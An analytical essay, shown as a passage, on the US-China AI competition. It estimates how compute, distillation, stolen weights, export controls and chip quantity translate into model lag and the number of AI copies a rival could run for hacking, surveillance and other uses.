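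Bauschard objects that a lead means little until someone specifies which capability it is in. Being a few months ahead on a general benchmark matters much less than having, say, a method of attack that the other side cannot detect or recover from. A larger lead is also not always safer. If Chinese leaders believe the United States is about to gain a lasting advantage, they may act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while they still can.

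Qian's question can be answered for a particular danger. The lead is long enough if defenders can find the weakness, fix it and get the fix into use before the rival has the capability. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were probably enough for the flaws that Mozilla found in Firefox, but they were not enough for open-source software. Maintainers released 629 fixes in about seven months, or 90 a month, and at that pace they would need about four years to deal with the reports still open in November. Some of those reports are wrong, and maintainers may get faster, perhaps with AI that also writes the fixes. But no plausible lead over China is four years long, so faster repairs would protect this software more than a few extra months of lead would.

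## The case that hardware in quantity is dangerous even behind the frontier

Some people think a technological lead leaves much of the danger in place as long as the rival has enough chips. A rival that reaches a capability late can still use it on a large scale, and many uses of AI don't need the best model. Unrepaired flaws are also a bigger problem when an attacker can work on thousands of them at once.

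### Many hackers, many workers

In his interview with Huang, Patel accepted that Chinese labs could eventually train a model like Mythos Preview with the compute they had. He worried about how many copies they could run, because a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. If one copy needs a week to attack one organisation, a thousand copies can make 52,000 attempts a year, so whoever controls them has to choose targets carefully. A million copies can make 52 million attempts, enough to attack almost every organisation worth attacking and to try again whenever one changes its software.

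Huang answered that China already has more compute than such attacks require. Patel doesn't think there is such a threshold. In his view "any marginal compute is helpful", because a lab can use it to train a better model or run more copies. Huang replied that the same logic would apply to memory chips and even electricity, and asked Patel to admit that any marginal sale is good for American industry too.

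Huang is right that Patel's argument proves too much on its own. Almost anything a country imports helps it a little, and that is no reason to ban all trade. But the help from AI chips isn't little. If Chinese companies had received the H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for, and had used them like their other chips, they could have run about 40 per cent more copies of every model they had, without improving any of them. (Patel told Huang that he was playing devil's advocate and doesn't know whether the sales are a good idea.)

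In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares copies of an AI system to remote workers and argues that the number a country can employ depends directly on its compute. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so it can put about ten times as many of these workers into drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Heim expects this advantage to grow over time because their work adds to growth and innovation. He concludes that total compute matters more than whether the best Chinese model is as good as the best American one. He expected Chinese models to draw level during 2025, and they did not, but his argument does not depend on that prediction.

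Heim wrote this to reassure Americans, but it is less reassuring when applied to a rival. In economic competition, a country with a tenth as many AI workers as its competitor is at a serious disadvantage. The danger from an attack depends more on the absolute number of AI attackers than on the ratio. A hospital faces the same number of Chinese AI hackers whether American companies run ten times as many copies as China or a hundred times as many, unless some of the American copies are defending that hospital. Heim's reasoning also implies that selling chips to China makes China stronger even if its models never improve. By his measure, a rival with more compute than the leader would be ahead, even if its models scored lower on benchmarks.

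In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and thinks China is most likely to win in applications. He calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". By his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it relies on smuggled chips and copied methods to keep its models within a year or two of the American ones, and builds those models into robots, drones and missile targeting as quickly as it can. He says Chinese planners hope this will be enough to win if the smarter American AI is still only answering questions in a data centre.

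Alexander bases this account mostly on personal conversations. He makes a large exception for the case where American AI becomes superintelligent while Chinese AI is still a year or two away from it. He thinks China's advantage in drones would then no longer look impressive.

Anthropic's main advice to Washington is to extend the lead, and it considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but it concedes that intelligence is not enough. It argues that China could gain advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit" if it adopted near-frontier models in its economy and security services faster than democracies did, and sold them cheaply abroad. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly behind, but the Chinese military's hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

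Alexander and Anthropic give good reasons to think that a rival can be dangerous even behind the frontier, but weaker reasons to worry about its chips, because robots and drones depend at least as much on factories as on chips. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations told a House hearing that Chinese factories installed about 300,000 new industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed 30,000 (*US warns of China AI, robot threat*). China did this with a small share of the world's AI processing power.

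### How many copies a late rival can run

The number of copies of a model a country can run is its inference compute divided by the compute each copy uses. A rival normally has less inference compute than the leader. But the compute per copy falls quickly as developers find more efficient ways to reach the same level of capability, and a rival that reaches that level later benefits from all the efficiency gains made since the leader reached it.

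Roodman and Bye (2026) measured these savings for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

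Suppose the leader has eight million chips for inference and the rival has one million, which is close to the present ratio. The leader reaches a new capability first, when each copy needs eight chips, so it can run one million copies. The rival reaches the same capability seven months later. By then the number of chips each copy needs has fallen by a factor of 13^(7/12), or about 4.5, to 1.8. The rival can therefore run about 560,000 copies, or 56% as many as the leader could at first.

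The leader is still far ahead at that date. Its eight million chips can now run about 4.5 million copies of the same model, or fewer copies of a better one. But anyone who worried about what a million copies could do when the capability was new should worry almost as much about 560,000 copies under the rival's control.

More generally, if the rival has a fraction *r* of the leader's compute, the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, and the lag is *L* months, then the rival starts with

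*r* × *g*^(*L*/12)

times as many copies as the leader started with. This number goes up as the lag gets longer. A rival that is a full year behind, and still has an eighth of the compute, starts with 1.6 times as many copies as the leader did. So a longer lead does nothing to reduce the number of copies that defenders eventually face.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the price of AI measures the compute it uses, because prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors bring the price down. For a lag of seven months, the early rate seems the right one, and it would let the rival start with 1.55 times as many copies as the leader did. But if much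 of the early fall is a disappearing premium, the compute per copy falls much less than the price, and the rival would start with fewer copies than that. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, which doesn't help a rival with a fixed stock of them.

Other estimates of the fall are lower. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance falls between five- and tenfold a year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms together. The paper also cites an estimate of only 3.2-fold for the questions of a mathematics competition, AIME 2024. The rival's starting number depends a good deal on which rate is right:

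| Fall in cost per year | Source of the rate | Fall over seven months | Rival's copies, if the leader started with 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | AIME 2024, in *The Price of Progress* | 2.0-fold | 250,000 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, low end | 2.6-fold | 320,000 |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, high end | 3.8-fold | 480,000 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 4.5-fold | 560,000 |
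| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, early rate | 12.4-fold | 1,550,000 |

Compute per copy probably falls more slowly than price, so the true number is more likely to be near the top of the table than the bottom. Even 250,000 copies would be far more than the thousand hackers in Patel's comparison.

The calculation also assumes that the rival gets the same efficiency gains as the leader. Chinese labs are good at improving efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Alibaba stores its models' weights as less precise numbers, which can halve the memory the models need without making their output worse. But a Chinese model can lose some of these savings by using more tokens per task, as DeepSeek's did. If the rival's model needs twice as many tokens per task, its 560,000 copies do the work of 280,000.

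Finally, the example assumes that both countries' compute stays constant and that both use the same share of it for inference. If the rival's compute instead doubles every year, the rival has about 1.5 times as much after seven months and can start with 840,000 copies. A rival that wanted to mount a large attack could also move chips from training to inference for a few weeks.

### Which uses need a frontier model

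For many purposes, Chinese models have been good enough for some time. A weaker model is more likely to be enough for a task that doesn't get harder when the other side's AI improves. Reading a citizen's messages doesn't get harder when an American lab releases a better model, but finding a new flaw in a web browser does if the browser's developers have already used that model to remove the flaws a weaker one can find.

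**Surveillance and censorship** pass this test most clearly, because an American lead in models does almost nothing to prevent them. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and punish others, and that AI may remove this limit. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data and monitor communications throughout Xinjiang, and the government uses AI to censor speech.

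Refusing to sell China more chips may not prevent much state surveillance. Suppose the Chinese state wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day for each of 1.4 billion people. That is about 160 million tokens a second. A model that uses 30 billion of its weights for each token needs about 60 billion operations per token, so an H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed can read more than 6,000 tokens a second. If the work were spread evenly over the day, about 25,000 H100s could do it, which is less than one per cent of China's compute. For reading text, Huang is right that China passed the threshold long ago. Analysing video takes far more compute per person, so additional chips would matter more there.

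In **influence campaigns**, a state tries to shape opinion abroad with posts, images and videos that appear to come from ordinary people. The Chinese military wants AI for this. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University studied thousands of the military's procurement requests from three years, several of which ask for deepfake tools. The military is also developing systems to identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. Existing models can write convincing posts, and more chips can produce more of them. At some point, though, the supply of plausible accounts and people's attention limits a campaign more than compute does.

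**Routine intrusion** means breaking into networks with known methods, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched flaws. It needs a competent model, but the model doesn't have to discover anything new. The number of copies matters a lot, because many organisations have poor security and each copy can work on a different one. Anthropic says that the Chinese government already uses AI to hack major corporations and government agencies, and that the military has bought DeepSeek models for offensive cyber operations.

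**Drone control** is an unusual case because the chips are often on the drone instead of in a data centre. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a drone that has to keep working without it needs a model small enough to run on board. The less precise weights that Brookings describes let models fit on smaller devices. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and the procurement requests include swarms that find, track and attack targets together. Large data centres are useful for training and simulation, but Bauschard notes that a country with more AI chips still has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories and organise the military units.

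A state with large amounts of hardware can also sell AI to other countries. In Anthropic's worse scenario, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres in poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it runs its own AI on American ones. The models running there are second-rate but cheap, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them. Price already attracts American companies to Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a congressional investigation found them in use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. But anyone can download these models and run them on American hardware, so limiting China's chips would do little to stop American companies from using them.

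Some uses do need a model at or near the frontier. New exploits, methods of attack that nobody has defended against, are worth most to whoever finds them first. The same is true of much weapons research, where a design is valuable because it beats what the other side has. Anthropic also expects frontier models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. For these purposes, a rival with a million copies of an old model may get very little, though that depends on how far numbers can replace ability.

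What counts as a frontier task also changes, as it did for hacking between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Once the rival has caught up on a task, the number of copies it can run matters for that task too, and the arithmetic above gives a rough idea of that number.

### What the military evidence shows

The evidence that the Chinese military wants AI is strong, but most of it concerns purchases and research. A request for a drone swarm doesn't show that the swarm exists or works. The Georgetown researchers' most useful finding may be that many requests set short deadlines so that units can test cheap technology that is already available, in the hope that small gains will add up. A military that buys this way doesn't have to wait for a frontier model.

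A rival behind the frontier can also use the leader's models to train its own. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This is distillation for a narrow purpose, so the resulting system doesn't have to match the American model in general. Once it exists, the military can run as many copies as its chips allow. Papers and patents are a long way from working weapons, but these show that the models behind the American lead can contribute to the threat the lead is meant to limit.

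### Can organisations use that many copies?

Chips are useful only to an organisation that knows what to do with them, which is a serious problem for the volume argument. A cyber unit might have enough chips to run a million copies of an AI model but only enough staff and procedures to use the results of 10,000. The other 990,000 copies would add nothing, and neither would more chips. This contradicts Patel's claim that any additional compute helps.

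In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have gained power from general technologies such as electricity more by spreading them widely through their economies than by inventing them first. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If Ding is right, counting China's chips overstates the threat it poses, but a lead in models is also worth less than its supporters think.

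In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, even if AI finds new drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years. The paper is about society in general rather than armies, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes endanger lives, and mistakes endanger lives in most decisions to use a weapon.

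Qian thinks Americans regularly mistake China's resources for useful capabilities and its ambitions for achievements. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is less of an advantage in AI than many people think, because industry uses almost two-thirds of it and power is no use for AI without advanced chips. Qian doesn't extend this argument to the chips themselves, though one could say they are of little use without organisations that can use them. She considers advanced chips and memory the main constraint on China's computing power, so her argument is no reason to be relaxed about supplying them.

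The most specific evidence about the Chinese military comes from Lim (2026), *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, counted articles in the military's newspaper that affirm a human commander's right to make the final decision, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping was removing experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. This left the commission with only Xi and one other member, who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the military's key posts have a permanent holder.

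Lim argues that the purges also damage the data that military AI needs. Officers who fear punishment have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. An AI system that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration, and its answer may look more trustworthy because a computer produced it. Lim suggests Xi may be betting on AI to repair the harm his own political control has done. More chips would not correct false reports, but they might make a badly informed leader more confident, which is dangerous in a different way.

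### Where adoption is easy

These obstacles are much larger in some organisations than in others. Lim's evidence concerns command, where AI needs honest reports from many units and generals have to trust its advice. A hacking unit has a much simpler task. It already works on computers, it can test an attack on its own copy of the target's software, and it can assign copies of the AI to more targets without reorganising an army.

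Attackers may even absorb AI more easily than defenders such as the open-source maintainers who fell behind on Anthropic's reports. An attacker doesn't have to write fixes and can ignore the reports that turn out to be wrong. If nine attempts in ten fail, the attacker has mostly lost compute, which is exactly what a state with many chips can afford to lose. (Failures do have a cost when they alert the victim, so this works less well for espionage that has to stay secret.)

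China is also quick to adopt AI in some parts of the civilian economy. Brookings reports that Chinese robotaxi services are expanding rapidly, that delivery drones and driverless delivery vehicles are becoming common in cities such as Shenzhen, and that the government supports the use of AI in manufacturing, education and health care. This makes it risky to count on slow adoption as a defence, particularly in drones, where China has both the factories and the engineers. It doesn't refute Ding, who is concerned with whole economies over decades, and success with robotaxis is weak evidence of how readily the general staff would adopt AI.

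Anthropic goes further and claims that China could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", but offers no evidence. The claim is plausible for a hacking tool, since the new model can replace the old one in existing software. But a drone swarm has to work with ships, aircraft and cautious officers, so years seems more likely.

Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as the starting point of analysis because institutions can remove them. Rivals can remove them too. A state that cannot use a million copies of a model today may learn to, and the chips it buys now will stay useful for several years while it learns. But the immediate effect of more hardware depends on what else is scarce. More chips would add little to the surveillance of text, for which China already has plenty of compute, or to drone production, which depends on factories. They would add most to large-scale hacking,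 where the models are already good enough, the organisations can use them, and there are more targets than people to attack them.

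## How additional hardware turns into frontier capability

The chips that run copies of an old model can also train a new one. Some people therefore doubt that a state with many chips will have worse models for long, because it will use those chips to catch up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considered China's talent, energy and companies and still concluded that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

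### Larger training runs and more experiments

The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. About 160,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do this in three months. Those chips amount to roughly six per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk counted in April. China therefore had enough chips for a run of this size, but many companies share them.

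Chinese labs want to train larger models but lack the chips. Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters and has had to postpone it. In late November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu says a new design lets the smaller model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better methods can replace some of the missing hardware. Moonshot is more exposed because it trains on rented chips, mostly abroad. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that computing capacity in China couldn't make up for losing them, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

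Labs also need chips to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which could copy American methods, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic argues that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A lab with more chips can try more ideas, so it finds more improvements and gets more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models do more of the research.

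One objection is that scarcity makes researchers inventive. DeepSeek has found several ways to save compute, and a small lab risks less than a large one when it tests an unproven idea in a training run. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models. American labs also read DeepSeek's papers, and an improvement that both sides adopt doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

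### Copying from the leader

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps the rival more than the leader, because the leader has no better model to learn from. American labs now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. A lab that distils the finished model can skip much of this trial and error. For example, after DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

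Distillation takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 32 billion weights on those tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could do in about three weeks. Most of the compute goes into training a student model that is large enough to benefit. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a PhD-level science exam, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. More chips therefore make distillation more useful, because they allow a bigger student.

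How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Epoch AI's evidence varies a lot from test to test, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Epoch AI's article guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. A benefit that large would help American labs' competitors more than any chip sale now under discussion. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

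Methods spread too, through papers, conversations and researchers who change jobs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method on the first day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would be working on something else by then.

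### Stolen weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would not need to train the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew wide attention to this danger in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series arguing that American labs protected their algorithms and weights so poorly that China could steal them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. The first is an argument and the second a story, so they show how theft could matter rather than how likely it is.

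Once a rival has the weights, chips are the main limit on what it can do with them. In the earlier example, a rival with an eighth of the leader's chips developed the capability itself and started seven months after the leader with about 560,000 copies. If it instead steals the weights on the first day, it can run 125,000 copies immediately, before defenders have had any time to prepare.

A stolen model also becomes outdated when the leader trains a successor. The thief then has to steal again or use the stolen model to help build its own, and building takes chips. Theft therefore makes export controls less effective at delaying dangerous capabilities, but not pointless. ChinaTalk warns that cutting China off from rented compute makes good security at American labs more important.

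### How many months a compute advantage is worth

The earlier rule, that each doubling of an advantage adds a fixed number of months to the lead, can be written as a formula. If the leader trains with *R* times as much compute as the rival, and both increase their training compute *g*-fold each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *R*. Solving for *t* gives

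*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

With a ratio of 8 and growth of 4.5 times a year, the formula gives a lag of about 17 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth since 2020 at 5 times a year, with a range of 4 to 6. That shortens the lag to about 16 months, with a range of 14 to 18. The measured lag is only six or seven months, so the formula leaves out something important.

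The formula leaves out better algorithms. While the rival waits for its compute to grow, methods also improve, and it can use many of them. The Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage amounts to a 13-month lead implies that compute and methods together improve about 13-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, methods must improve about 2.6-fold. The 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices is a separate measurement. The table shows the formula's results with and without better methods.

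| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if only compute grows (5-fold a year) | Lag if methods improve too (13-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 8-fold | 16 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 21 months | 13 months |

If distillation is worth four times as many chips, it reduces a 16-fold advantage to a fourfold one, and the expected lag falls to six and a half months, almost exactly the measured lag. But the match is probably partly luck, because leaked methods also shorten the gap and the measured lag understates the real one.

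The estimated lag is too short because outsiders date models by their release, and American labs often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. With two months added, the lag is eight or nine months, and a smaller effect from distillation would be enough to explain it.

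scaling01 also separates two gaps that people often confuse. One is how long ago the leader had what the rival has now, and for Kimi K3 in July that was four to five months. The other is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. On the trend for Chinese models as a group, scaling01 expected them to match Mythos Preview's general score 11 months after its release, or a little under nine months if the fastest labs kept their pace. This second gap is the one that matters to defenders, who have to prepare for what the rival will be able to do next.

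Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI finds that developers have lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit they could reach around 2027. If training compute then grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new AI chips, an eightfold advantage would equal a lead of 27 months of compute growth instead of 16.

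### One lab or a whole country?

All of these calculations depend on whose compute goes into the ratio. Models are trained by individual labs, and chips spread across a dozen competing companies are of limited use to any one of them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes this its central point. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. He thought China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

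But Harithas expects the strategy to fail as training runs grow, because China can assemble 100,000 chips from smuggled, modified and domestic ones but will struggle to assemble millions. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run two years after Grok 4 would need 25 times as much compute as Grok 4 did, or about four million H100s for three months. By ChinaTalk's latest figures, China's clusters of more than 2,000 chips together have the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s. The largest American data centre alone now has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI.

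The AI Futures Project thinks China could almost erase the American advantage in chips by concentrating its own in one project. It estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. But American chips are divided among many companies, and the group expected the leading one to have 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. If China put 10 per cent of the world total into a single national project, the ratio between the two leading projects would be at most two to one. The formula for compute alone converts that to a lag of three to five months, close to the three to six months in the scenario.

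The scenario has China begin this concentration in 2026. There is little sign of it so far, as Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train separate models and compete for chips. The AI Futures Project predicted a lag close to the real one, but its reason for that prediction doesn't seem to hold.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* describes the present better. It compares spending by individual companies and finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI doubts that distillation, copied methods and Chinese inventions can make up for a difference that large, and expects the gap to stay about the same or grow over the next two or three years. The comparison is a little unfair to China, since ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than MiniMax or Zhipu.

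Compute matters most in both accounts, but they differ on how much of it a Chinese lab will have. That depends partly on the Chinese government. If it merged the leading labs' hardware and reduced a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one, the lag in compute would fall from 17 months to five without any new chips. But the merger would take chips away from companies that need them to serve customers, and engineers would have to make Nvidia and Huawei hardware in different places work together. The United States could respond with a merger of its own, because the top American labs also use only part of the available compute.

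### What the remote access rule might delay

ChinaTalk modeled the November rule to estimate the effect of taking hardware away. The model compares the compute Chinese firms will have under the rule with what they would have had without it. A three-month delay means China gets in June the compute it would otherwise have had in March. The model counts only large clusters, including rented ones.

The result depends most on the share of rented compute that the rule stops, which accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's estimates. That share depends on which data centres the rule covers, how many licences the government grants and how many chips reach Chinese companies anyway. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the rented frontier compute it can see. If the rule covers 95 per cent, officials approve a fifth of applications by volume and 30 per cent of the rest leaks, the rule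 stops about 53 per cent. Each ten percentage points stopped adds a little over a month of delay, so China's compute would be delayed by about six months by the end of 2028. If officials instead approve half of applications and half of the rest leaks, the delay is less than three months.

Leaks on that scale are plausible. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and had planned to rent capacity in Malaysia. But the model omits the new checks on foreign chip factories. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu because of these checks, and this could add to the delay.

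A six-month delay in compute puts Chinese models less than six months further behind, because Chinese labs keep benefiting from better methods while they wait for chips. If China's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the delay leaves it with about 37 per cent less than it would have had. This raises the ratio between the two countries' compute by a factor of about 1.6, which adds roughly two months to the lag by the table's second formula.

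The rule may affect flagship models sooner than this average suggests. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Voice of America that limits on renting would have a major impact on the large first stage of training, when a flagship model acquires its basic abilities. He said defences against distillation affect the later refinement of models between flagship releases. The rule's effect on flagship models depends largely on whether Huawei's chips can take over the first stage. DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on them, according to the Hindustan Times article *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, China's domestic chips will be more useful for frontier training than they have been so far.

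### Why the last few months may be the hardest to close

Distillation has become harder since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. One of Reuters' sources said that such safeguards are part of the reason Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its defences work, but the delay is some independent evidence that they do.

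The defences have gaps. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the code and the steps Claude takes remain visible, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check it and then train on what works. ChinaTalk also describes a Chinese grey market for access to Claude, where some resellers offer their customers' conversations as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow to 12–24 months by 2028 if it and the US government could stop both distillation and evasion of the chip controls.

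Even successful copying has a limit, because a model that imitates Claude learns only what Claude can already do. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that says he thinks a lab can keep narrowing the gap through distillation but will find it difficult to overtake its rivals that way. Another report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. As a rival catches up, it has less to copy and depends more on its own experiments.

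Published methods may also be worth less to a lab with fewer chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined why training became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small model, measured how much extra compute it then needed, and found that the improvements they tested together saved less than a factor of ten. They then trained models of various sizes with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. They conclude that most of the progress helps only those who train at large scale.

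That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 29 million weights and frontier models have trillions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods for large-scale training because compute was growing, in which case labs with fewer chips could look for methods that suit them better. The leading Chinese labs also work at a large scale compared with these experiments, so they probably already get most of the benefit of a published method.

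If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, extra hardware becomes more valuable to a rival. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute. A rival with good algorithms but too few chips has *T* smaller than *A*, so its capability is *T*². If it doubles its compute, *C* quadruples, because it can also make better use of methods it already knows. Nobody thinks the real effect is that strong, but it runs in the same direction.

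Hardware brings the rival closer to the frontier only if its compute grows faster than the leader's. If both grow at the same rate, the rival eventually gets every capability but stays the same number of months behind. Rhodium Group projects that the leader's compute advantage over China in 2030 will be between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1. If methods keep improving, those ratios correspond to lags of about five and 13 months without distillation. If distillation were still worth four times as many chips, it would turn a threefold disadvantage into a Chinese lead. But copying alone cannot produce a lead, so distillation would have to become less valuable as China caught up, and China would need its own discoveries to pull ahead.

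## Can quantity make up for quality, in chips and in models?

A rival that is behind in chips and models may try to compensate with numbers. It can link many older chips where the leader uses fewer new ones, or let a weaker model try a task a thousand times where a better model needs one attempt. If this works well, a seven-month lead is little protection against a state with millions of chips, but if it works badly, most of those chips are useless for the hardest and most dangerous tasks.

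### Three older chips for one new one

In his interview with Patel, Huang asked why China couldn't just put together "4x, 10x, as many chips", since its energy is practically free. New chips do more work per unit of electricity, but Huang thinks this matters little to a country with electricity to spare. He also said that China's chips are essentially as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper chips.

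Heim estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected in July 2025 show what this ratio of three to one includes:

| | One B200 | One 910C | Three 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (trillions) | 2,250 | 752 | 2,256 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 192 | 128 | 384 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
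| Links to other chips (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| Power (watts) | 1,000 | 700 | 2,100 |

Three 910Cs perform as many operations per second as one B200 and have twice as much memory. They also have slightly more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data from memory to its arithmetic units. Bandwidth matters in inference because a chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it produces tokens.

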